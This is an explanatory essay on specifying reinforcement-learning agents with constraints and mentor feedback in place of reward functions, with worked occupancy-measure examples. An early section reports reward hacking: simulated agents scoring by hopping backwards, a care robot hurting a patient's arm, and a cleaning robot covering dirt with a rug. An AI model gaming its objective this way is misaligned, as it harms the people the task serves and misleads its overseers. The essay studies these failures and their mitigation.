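# Specifying agent behaviour with constraints and mentor feedback instead of reward functions

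## Rewards, occupancy measures, constraints and mentors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by taking actions, observing the results and gradually changing its behaviour. People usually specify the behaviour they want with a reward function, which assigns one number to each step. The agent then searches for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward.

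Besides writing a reward function, designers have at least two ways to tell an agent what to do. They can set limits on how often the agent may or must do something. For example, a delivery robot should bump into people on fewer than one trip in a thousand. Or they can give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows it what to do, takes over, or corrects it. Neither has to replace the reward altogether. Most constrained problems still include a reward to maximise, and theorists usually use reward to measure how well a mentored agent does.

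People look beyond rewards because a hand-written reward is hard to balance and easy to exploit. A single number has to trade off several competing aims, and *RDA* (2026), which presents a system for automating reward design, describes tuning by hand as slow and brittle. The agent can also exploit whatever the number leaves out, collecting reward in a way that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. The fault may lie in the scoring rule or in an environment with bugs and missing restrictions, though *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the boundary is fuzzy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that in HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid-robot tasks, the rewards for walking and crawling also give high scores for hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place. It also describes a simulated care task in which a robot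 scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, deliberately reproduced this failure on a small scale. A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid and earns a reward for every cell that its sensor does not read as dirty. It can earn the same reward by covering dirt with a rug as by carrying it to the bin. An agent trained on this reward alone covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then added a fixed penalty for covering dirt and for ending the episode while still holding dirt. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, but finished the episode holding a third. This is weak evidence for constraints in general because the experiment used one fixed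 layout, the new agent also learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, and Osei had to know about the exploits before penalising them.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action. A starting distribution q(s) gives the probability that an episode begins in state s.

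A policy π specifies the agent's action in each state if it is deterministic, or a probability distribution over actions if it is stochastic. Policies could depend on the whole history, but Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that this does not raise the attainable reward, so most of the theory is limited to policies that depend only on the current state.

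The reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to each state-action pair. Agents usually maximise a discounted total, in which the reward at step t counts with weight γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. This is equivalent to leaving rewards undiscounted and ending the episode with probability 0.1 after each step.

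Most of the ideas below can be shown in an environment with two states, s0 and s1, and two actions, a1 and a2. The agent starts in s0, and either action moves it to the other state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this environment to give an example of a task that no reward function expresses, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) works through it with a discount factor of 0.9. The four deterministic policies are π11, π12, π21 and π22, where the first digit gives the action taken in s0 and the second gives the action taken in s1. The arithmetic is easy because the choice of action doesn't affect where the agent goes, but a designer may still care which actions it takes.

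### Occupancy measures and their geometry

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

In the two-state environment, whatever the agent does, it is in s0 at even steps, starting at step 0, and in s1 at odd steps. The discounted visits to s0 are therefore 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The visits to s1 are 0.9 times that, or about 4.74. Together they total 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). The policy determines only how each state's visits are split between a1 and a2.

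| Policy | (s0, a1) | (s0, a2) | (s1, a1) | (s1, a2) | Total use of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π11 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| π12 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| π21 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 |
| π22 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 10 |

Some papers, including *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021), multiply all the entries by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1. The 5.26 then becomes 0.526, and nothing else changes.

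The occupancy measure is useful because it contains everything about a policy that a reward function can respond to. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability of that pair at step t times its reward. Multiply by γᵗ, add up over t, and collect the terms for each pair, and the result is

J(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a)

which is the dot product of the occupancy measure with the rewards written as a list. If a1 in s0 pays 1, a2 in s1 pays 2, and everything else pays nothing, then π12 earns 5.26 × 1 + 4.74 × 2, or about 14.74.

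Not every list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. An agent that starts in s0 and has to alternate cannot spend all its time in s1. The flow equations capture what is possible. For every state s,

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = q(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′)

where the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. The left side is the total of visits to s. The right side is the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from every state. In the example, 5.26 = 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 for s0, and 4.74 = 0 + 0.9 × 5.26 for s1.

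Any non-negative solution of these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, and a simple division recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′)

So the measure (2.63, 2.63, 4.74, 0), with entries in the order of the table, belongs to the policy that chooses each action with equal probability in s0 and always takes a1 in s1. Recovering the policy this way works because the flow equations have only one solution for a fixed policy, so the recovered policy must have the occupancy measure it was computed from. The division fails for a state with no visits. The policy can take any action there, because policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same occupancy measure.

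The flow equations and the requirement that no entry be negative are all linear, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), so none can grow without limit. The occupancy measures therefore form a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives its dimension as the number of states times one less than the number of actions. In the example, the dimension is two and the polytope is a rectangle. One side measures the use of a2 in s0, from 0 to 5.26, and the other measures the use of a2 in s1, from 0 to 4.74.

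The four deterministic policies sit at the corners of the rectangle, and in every finite MDP the corners of the set of occupancy measures are likewise the measures of deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this roughly as follows. A deterministic policy's measure is zero for every action the policy never takes. If it were an average of two other measures, those would have to be zero for the same actions, because measures are never negative. The other two policies would then take the same actions as the first in every state they visit, so all three measures would be identical. Conversely, every corner of a polytope is the only maximum of some linear function, which here is a reward function. Every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so the corner must be that policy's measure. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in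 Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same correspondence for long-run averages instead of discounted totals, assuming that every policy settles into a single recurring set of states.

Maximising a reward is therefore a linear program, which means going as far as possible in one direction inside a polytope. The solution is a corner, or a whole edge or face if there is a tie. Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to explain why optimising a slightly wrong proxy reward can backfire. If the proxy differs enough from the true reward, the optimisation ends up at a different corner, and the true reward rises at first and then falls. They found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments on small simulated environments.

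Occupancy measures don't capture every difference in behaviour. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode and follows π12 for the whole episode on heads and π21 on tails. This is called a mixed policy, and its occupancy measure is (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37), the average of the two rows in the table. An agent that tosses a new coin at every step has the same occupancy measure, but it will often take the same action in both states within an episode, which the mixed policy never does. Because their measures are equal, the two agents satisfy the same instructions about expected totals.

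### Constraints and target sets

A constraint on expected totals limits the expected discounted sum of a quantity c(s, a) that the designer can record at each step, such as energy used or collisions. This sum is again a dot product with the occupancy measure, so a limit on it keeps only the part of the polytope on one side of a hyperplane. Miura's example requires the total use of a2 to lie between 2 and 8. The policies π12 and π21 meet this requirement, with totals of 4.74 and 5.26, while π11 (0) and π22 (10) do not.

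Combining such limits with a reward gives a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a formalism that Altman (1999) introduced in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*:

maximise Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a), subject to Σ ρ(s, a) · cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for each cost i

Belomestny and colleagues write the limits as lower bounds, which is equivalent to flipping the sign of each cost. With finitely many states and actions, a CMDP is still a linear program over occupancy measures.

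However, its solution need not be deterministic. Suppose every use of a2 earns a reward of 1, but the discounted use of a2 in s1 may total at most 2. Without the limit, π22 is best and earns 10. With the limit, the best policy always takes a2 in s0 and takes it in s1 with probability 2/4.74, about 0.42, for a total of 7.26. The best deterministic policy that respects the limit is π21, which earns 5.26. The limit creates a new corner partway along an old edge, and the agent can reach it only by randomising. No fixed penalty on a2 in s1 singles out this policy, because the agent always takes a2 there if the penalty is below 1 per use, never takes it if the penalty is above 1, and is indifferent at exactly 1.

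The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed it badly in some runs. This matters a great deal if the limit is on injuries, for example.

Separate upper limits also cannot express every sensible requirement. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) allows a more general form. At each step the environment returns a measurement vector, which is a list of numbers, and the designer chooses a target set for the vector's expected discounted total. The task is to find a policy, possibly a mixed one, whose total lies in that set. In the paper's grid world, the measurements are the distance travelled, whether the agent hits a rock, and which cells it visits. The target set caps the path length and the probability of hitting a rock, and requires visits to be spread almost evenly over the grid. The evenness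 requirement depends on all the visit counts together, so a separate cap on each count would not capture it. A designer who also wants to maximise a reward can add it to the vector and search for the highest total reward that is still attainable.

The target set has to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. So if two policies are acceptable, any lottery between them must be too. This rules out requirements such as "either always use a2 or never use it", because a fifty-fifty lottery between π11 and π22 has a total of 5, which is neither 0 nor 10.

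### Mentors, queries and regret

A designer who uses constraints still has to know in advance what to count. A mentor can help where nobody has written the rule down. The mentor is a person or trusted policy that the agent can query, either by asking for an action or by handing over control. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent observes the state and decides whether to query. If it does, it learns which action the mentor would take there before it picks its own. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the mentor is called an "advisor", and a query is a special action that has the advisor act in the agent's place. The agent then observes both the advisor's action and the state that follows.

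Regret is how much less the agent earns than a comparison policy would have. Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy, while Plaut and colleagues compare it with the mentor, who may be worse than optimal. A no-regret algorithm is one whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For example, its total regret might be 100 after ten thousand steps and 1,000 after a million.

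Regret alone is not enough to judge a mentored agent. Under the definition of Plaut and colleagues, an agent that queries the mentor at every step and copies the mentor's answer has no regret, but it has not become any more independent. They therefore also require the number of queries to grow more slowly than the number of steps. Under Kosoy's definition, an agent that always delegates can fall far short of the optimum, because the advisor must avoid irreversible mistakes but needs only a small chance of taking the best action.

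Regret also depends on the state in which the comparison policy starts. Some definitions start it in whatever state the agent has already reached. An agent that has wrecked its car then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from that state. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same state and let each follow its own path, so the wreck counts against the agent at every remaining step.

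A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover its losses, and traps are the main reason researchers in this area use mentors. Kosoy gives an example with two environments. In one, the first action earns a reward of 1 at every step and the second leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the other, the actions swap roles. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot do well in both, because it can only find out which environment it is in by risking the trap. If a mentor who avoids the trap is available, the learner can find this out safely with one query.

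## What each kind of instruction tells the learner

A reward function, a constraint and a mentor's answer leave the learner with different things to guess. Suppose that in the two-state environment one designer gives a reward of 1 for every use of a2, another limits the total discounted use of a2 to 6, and a third lets the agent query a mentor once, in s0, where the mentor answers a2.

| Instruction | Deterministic policies that remain | What the learner still has to guess |
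|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 for each a2 | π22 | Nothing about the goal |
| At most 6 discounted uses of a2 | π11, π12, π21 | Which of the three to prefer |
| Mentor answers a2 in s0 | π21, π22 | What to do in s1, and how much the choice in s0 matters |

The reward picks out π22 as the best policy and also ranks π21 above π12 and π12 above π11, so an agent that fails to find the best policy can still tell which of two others is better. This matters because trained agents are rarely optimal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) lists reliable comparison of suboptimal policies among the advantages of basing rewards on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles.

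The limit only divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable. It cuts one corner off the rectangle of occupancy measures and leaves about two thirds of the area. Within that area, an agent that never uses a2 does as well as one that always uses it in s0. The algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues measures how far a failing policy is from the target set, which is useful during training, but the distance is zero for every policy inside the set.

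The mentor's answer leaves only one side of the rectangle, where the agent always takes a2 in s0 and may do anything in s1. The agent doesn't find out whether a1 would have been slightly worse or disastrous, so it can't tell how careful it needs to be in s0.

Combining instructions can help. Together, the limit and the mentor's answer leave only π21, because π22 uses a2 too often and the other two policies take a1 in s0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for learning a reward from data. If each of two data sources rules out some rewards that the other cannot, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

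### Which changes leave a reward's meaning intact

Different reward functions can give the same instruction. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, so the ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious change, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

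new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

In the two-state environment, let Φ(s0) = 0 and Φ(s1) = 10. Moving from s0 to s1 then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 10. For an agent that starts in s0 and keeps moving back and forth, the discounted changes are +9, −9, +7.29, −7.29, and so on. All four policies keep their old totals. In general, after discounting, one move adds a state's potential and the next subtracts it, leaving only the starting state's potential. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same in any environment.

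Designers use shaping to give the agent hints along the way, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal. If the agent gains a bonus for approaching and loses nothing for retreating, it may do best by going back and forth. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting reward when the agent retreats. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change to the reward function, apart from positive scaling, may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

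Even adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. It doesn't in the two-state environment, because an extra 1 per step adds 10 to every policy's total. But if the agent can end the episode early, the extra 1 per step rewards it for prolonging the episode.

Some changes to the reward keep the same best policy but alter the ranking below it. Suppose the designer raises the reward for a2 in s1 from 1 to 2. The best policy is still π22, but π12 now earns 9.47 and beats π21, which still earns 5.26. Nobody would notice until something ruled out π22, as the limit of 6 does. Under that limit, the change in reward moves the best deterministic policy from π21 to π12. So a designer who plans to add constraints later needs to get the whole ranking right.

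The sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. An agent that can have 2 for certain will prefer it to an even chance of 0 or 3, which is worth 1.5 on average. If the designer squares all the rewards, their order stays the same, but the certain option is now worth 4 and the gamble 4.5, so the agent will prefer the gamble.

### How much richer feedback helps

An agent in training often can't read the reward function and sees only a score for what it has just tried. According to *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026), which trains models on written guidance from a language model, a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, however long the response being scored. The maximum for written feedback rises with the length of the feedback, though a long comment can still be useless.

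*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain more carefully. In its main example, a learner must find a hidden chain of L correct reasoning steps, choosing each step from |S| options. The reward is 1 if the whole chain is right and 0 otherwise. The paper compares four kinds of feedback by their transfer eluder dimension. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts still leaves real doubt about the reward for the next one.

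| Feedback after each attempt | How the difficulty grows | For 5 steps with 10 options each, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is right (the reward) | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct chain | constant | 1 |

With the reward alone, the learner has to try whole chains until one works. If the feedback locates the first mistake, the learner can solve one step at a time, but it still has to search through the options for that step. A correction removes that search too. A mentor who corrects the agent's first wrong move gives the third kind of feedback, and one who demonstrates the task gives the fourth.

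Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that if feedback lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, learning from it is no harder, by their measure, than learning from the reward itself. Their algorithm, HELiX, receives no rewards, but its regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts.

These results assume that the learner can check a hypothesis against the feedback and that the feedback is not systematically misleading. The model also has no states, so a bad attempt cannot harm later ones. The paper's experiments, on Battleship and Minesweeper, compare algorithms rather than kinds of feedback, so the evidence for an exponential gain is the mathematical example, which suits step-by-step correction very well. I expect smaller gains where mistakes are harder to locate.

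The best kind of feedback also depends on how much of it the designer can collect. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds by how many candidate rewards each rules out. With five queries, demonstrations ruled out the most, because each one implies that the demonstrated action is at least as good as every alternative. Emergency stops ruled out the fewest. With unlimited data, comparisons between pairs of trajectories did best, because a teacher can compare any two trajectories, including bad ones that no expert would demonstrate. The analysis assumes the teacher never makes mistakes.

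A mentor's mistakes can help a learner work out how much better one action is than another. Skalse and colleagues analyse experts who choose an action less often the worse it is. Under one common version of this model, if a mentor answers a2 in s0 about 73% of the time, the learner can infer that a2 is worth 1 more than a1, whereas if the mentor always answers a2, the learner can infer only that a2 is better. This works only if the learner knows exactly how the mentor's errors arise, and real people seldom fit the model.

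### What survives a change of environment

A reward the designer wrote usually still applies in a new environment. A reward of 1 for each a2 means the same thing wherever a2 is available, and the agent can use it to work out a new best policy. This is much of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour instead of copying it.

An inferred reward is less dependable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that standard methods can guarantee transfer to a new starting distribution, but not to arbitrary new transition probabilities or a new discount factor. Skalse and colleagues explain one way transfer can fail. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 in both. A learned reward of 100 for one room and −100 for the other also averages 0, so the expert's behaviour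 is consistent with both rewards. If the probability of reaching the first room then rises to 60%, the learned reward for that action averages 20 instead of 0. This example needs a reward that depends on the next state, but Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave ambiguity even when the reward has no such dependence.

Learned rewards transfer better when the demonstrations come from more varied environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which demonstrations from two experts in sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any other. Since demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environments that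 will most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Larian and colleagues also select environments, and in their simple grid worlds the learned rewards led to no regret on held-out layouts. Spreading the same number of queries at random did substantially worse.

A limit on visits may become impossible to meet when the environment changes. If the designer allows at most 6 discounted visits to s0, every policy in the two-state environment meets the limit, with 5.26 visits. But if a door jams and the agent can't leave s0, the visits total 10 and no policy meets it. A new starting state can also change which policies meet a limit. When the agent starts in s0, π12 meets a limit of 5 on the use of a2 and π21 exceeds it, but the reverse is true when the agent starts in s1. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy in a CMDP may depend on the starting distribution, whereas an ordinary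 MDP always has a policy that is best from every start.

However, an outright ban can transfer to a new environment better than a penalty. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two paths. One has a reward of 2 but crosses an unsafe state, and the other has a reward of 1 and is safe. An expert takes the safe path. A learner could explain this with a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state, which reduces the unsafe path's total to 0.5. In a new environment where the unsafe path has a reward of 2.5 and the safe path 0.5, the same penalty reduces the unsafe path's total only to 1, so the learner would prefer it. A learner that had inferred a ban would still avoid it.

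Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four grid worlds. After the rewards and dynamics changed, inferred penalties led to unsafe policies, but inferred bans did not. The paper's bound on the number of samples needed is higher for bans, by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. The safety guarantee covers only states forbidden in both environments and does not hold for limits above zero.

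Inferred bans can also depend on the environment where they were learned. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that learners tend to recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. For a car, these include being too close to a wall to brake in time. The learned ban would therefore be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lax for one with worse brakes.

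A mentor's action carries over least well to new situations, because it comes without the reason behind it. If the road on the left is closed, an agent with a reward can plan another route, but an agent told only "turn left here" has to ask again. Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer remains useful in similar states and becomes less reliable as states differ more. The designer then has to supply a measure of similarity that reflects what matters to the mentor.

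### What each asks of the designer

To write a reward function, a designer needs relative weights for everything that matters. For the delivery robot, the designer must decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision. If the weight is wrong, the robot will be too cautious or too reckless, and the designer may only find out by training it.

A constraint replaces this exchange rate with a threshold, such as one collision in a thousand trips. People often find a threshold easier to state and defend, but the designer needs a sensor that detects collisions and some evidence that the robot can meet the threshold. A threshold of zero may leave the robot no option except to stay still.

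A mentor must be competent and available when the agent asks, but doesn't have to set weights or thresholds. The agent may ask about situations that a competent person rarely gets into, such as a skid that a good driver would have avoided.

In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) work out when it is better to ask an expert for live labels than to use recorded demonstrations. Earlier theoretical work counted whole demonstrations and found no general advantage in asking. Li and Zhang instead count each state that the expert labels, and assume a live label takes C times as much effort as a recorded one. Their bounds favour asking when C is well below R/μ, where R is the largest possible total reward for an episode and μ is the reward lost to one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, if R is 1,000 and μ is 10, they favour asking when C is well below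 100.

In simulated robot-control tasks, the method matched or beat copying on several tasks with half as many labels. But the experts were trained neural networks, so the experiments don't account for the effort of keeping a person attentive. The advantage disappears when mistakes are irreversible, because μ is then close to R. The expert labels a state only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent is already in a trap.

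## Testing whether a reward function can express the requirement

A designer should check that some reward function can express the requirement before considering how hard that function would be to write. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that such a function always exists. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives.

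If the hypothesis is true, one kind of learning algorithm is enough for every goal, and the designer only has to find the right rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives it some mathematical support by pointing out that any single deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others. But a designer who already knows the right action in every state hardly needs a learning agent. The harder cases are requirements that accept several policies, demand randomness, or rank the policies that fall short.

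### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did, and between lotteries over histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

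- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise. The reverse also holds.
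- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the designer's preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee that every history h has a utility u(h) such that the designer ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The designer could then use the change in utility at each step as a reward, but calculating it may require remembering the whole history so far.

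The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and compare it with any other history h. If both begin with an extra step t, the axiom requires that

u(t followed by h) − u(t) = γ(t) · u(h)

If we call u(t) the reward r(t), then u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h). This is the usual discounted total, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The theorem has also been formalised in Lean, a computer proof checker.

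Some goals break these axioms. A person may have no way to compare a gain in justice with a loss of mercy, which violates completeness. Limits on expected totals violate two others. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 for each a2, but its discounted use of a2 in s1 may total at most 2. π22 breaks the limit, so the designer prefers π21. Now consider two lotteries, one that runs π22 with probability 1/4 and one that runs π21 with probability 1/4, where both run π11 otherwise. The lottery with π22 has an expected discounted use of a2 in s1 of 1.18, which is within the limit, and it earns 2.5, while the lottery with π21 earns 1.32. The designer now prefers the lottery with π22, even though both policies were mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion, so independence fails.

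Continuity fails because no mixture of π22 and the best policy within the limit is exactly as good as π21. On its own, the best policy is better than π21, earning 7.26 compared with 5.26. But it uses up the whole allowance, so mixing in any chance of π22 breaks the limit and makes the result worse than π21.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that such preferences are confused. If every collision is equally bad, a fixed penalty per collision is the right way to express that, and nobody's preference between two policies should change because of an alternative common to both. This objection is fair when the designer chose the limit, but it is weaker when the limit comes from a regulator or a contract, because the designer then has to meet it whether or not it reflects coherent preferences.

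### Requirements that no reward singles out

Abel and colleagues consider requirements stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each form, they find examples that no reward can express. The simplest is the "different actions" task in the two-state environment. The agent must use a different action in each state, so π12 and π21 are acceptable, while π11 and π22 are not.

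The trouble is that π12 and π21 together use each action once in each state, and so do π11 and π22. For every reward function, then,

J(π12) + J(π21) = J(π11) + J(π22)

If π12 and π21 are both optimal, the other two policies cannot earn more, so they must earn just as much for the sums to match, which makes all four optimal. Under the fifth axiom, a first step may shrink the difference between two futures but not reverse it. The task breaks this axiom because the designer wants a2 next if the agent began with a1, but a1 next if it began with a2.

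Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for requirements of this kind. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if the designer can list allowed actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only those actions. A designer can often apply this test without any calculation, by asking whether the rule for each state can be stated without mentioning what the agent does in other states. The requirement "always go in the same direction" fails because every direction would have to be allowed in every state, which would also let the agent change direction.

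For the same reason, a reward of this kind cannot by itself make an agent act randomly. An agent playing rock, paper, scissors should choose each move with equal probability, but if the reward makes all three moves optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. This matters for tasks such as security patrols, where the agent needs to be unpredictable.

For larger problems, Abel and colleagues give an efficient test that works in any finite environment with known transition probabilities. It treats the reward for each state-action pair as an unknown in a linear program. All acceptable policies must receive the same total reward, and every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state must receive less by some margin. The program maximises this margin. If the maximum is above zero, the solution is a suitable reward function; otherwise, none exists. In the "different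 actions" task, the equation above forces the margin to zero.

Checking changes to a policy's action in one state at a time is enough, because a policy is optimal if no such change improves it. With ten states and four actions, there are more than a million deterministic policies, but only 30 differ from a given policy in exactly one state.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not limited to contrived examples, but the experiments don't measure how often they affect real requirements, because designers don't choose acceptable policies at random.

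Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. They also extend the test to search for one reward that works in every environment on a finite list, which helps a designer who knows roughly where the agent will operate.

### Two tests with occupancy measures

A designer may be content if every acceptable policy scores above some threshold and every unacceptable one scores below it, even if the acceptable policies are not all optimal. Suppose π11, π12 and π21 are acceptable and π22 is not. No reward makes only the first three optimal, because by the equation above π22 would then be optimal too. But a reward of −1 for each a2 with a threshold of −6 separates them, since π21 scores −5.26 and π22 scores −10. This is the limit of 6 from the previous section, written as a reward.

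However, the instruction has to include the threshold. An agent that only maximises this reward will never use a2, although the designer was happy for it to do so half the time.

Miura gives two tests for whether thresholds work. Both use the convex hull of a set of policies, which is the set of all weighted averages of their occupancy measures.

1. One reward with a threshold is enough if and only if the hull of the good policies and the hull of the bad policies do not meet.
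2. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, are enough if and only if no bad policy lies in the hull of the good ones.

The second test is easier to pass because the designer can rule out each bad policy with a separate threshold, which is a constraint on an expected total. The designer never needs more thresholds than there are bad policies, and one threshold often rules out several.

The "different actions" task fails the first test. The good policies, π12 and π21, have these occupancy measures, with entries in the same order as before:

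(5.26, 0, 0, 4.74) and (0, 5.26, 4.74, 0)

The bad policies, π11 and π22, have these:

(5.26, 0, 4.74, 0) and (0, 5.26, 0, 4.74)

Both pairs have the same midpoint, (2.63, 2.63, 2.37, 2.37). The good policies are at two opposite corners of the rectangle of occupancy measures and the bad policies are at the other two, so the hulls are the diagonals, which cross at this midpoint. Any reward function gives the midpoint a single score, which is both the average of the two good policies' scores and the average of the two bad policies' scores. It would therefore have to be both above and below the threshold, so no reward function can separate the good policies from the bad ones.

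The task passes the second test, because neither π11 nor π22 lies on the diagonal between π12 and π21. Miura's solution is the earlier requirement of between 2 and 8 expected discounted uses of a2. The lower limit removes π11 and the upper limit removes π22. Together, these two constraints express a requirement that no single reward function can express, with or without a threshold.

Miura also proves that constraints can separate any set of good deterministic policies from any set of bad ones, as long as no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. Every deterministic policy is at a corner of the polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points in the polytope, so no bad policy can lie in the hull of the good ones. The condition on occupancy measures fails only when a good and a bad policy differ solely in states the agent never reaches, and nobody could tell such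 policies apart by watching the agent.

The proof may require one constraint for each bad policy, which could mean a million constraints in the environment with ten states. It shows that the constraints exist but does not give a practical way to write them.

The guarantee also does not cover randomised policies. The limits of 2 and 8 cut two small corners off the rectangle and leave about 84% of it. Tightening them to 4.74 and 5.26 leaves about a tenth. But an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step lies where the diagonals cross, so no convex constraint that accepts π12 and π21 can reject it, even though it often uses the same action in both states.

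Here is how the requirements compare. Except in the last row, only deterministic policies count.

| Acceptable policies | As the optimal policies of one reward | One reward with a threshold | Several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| π22 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| π11, π12 and π21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| π12 and π21 | No | No | Yes |
| π12 and π21, but not the coin-tossing policy | No | No | No |

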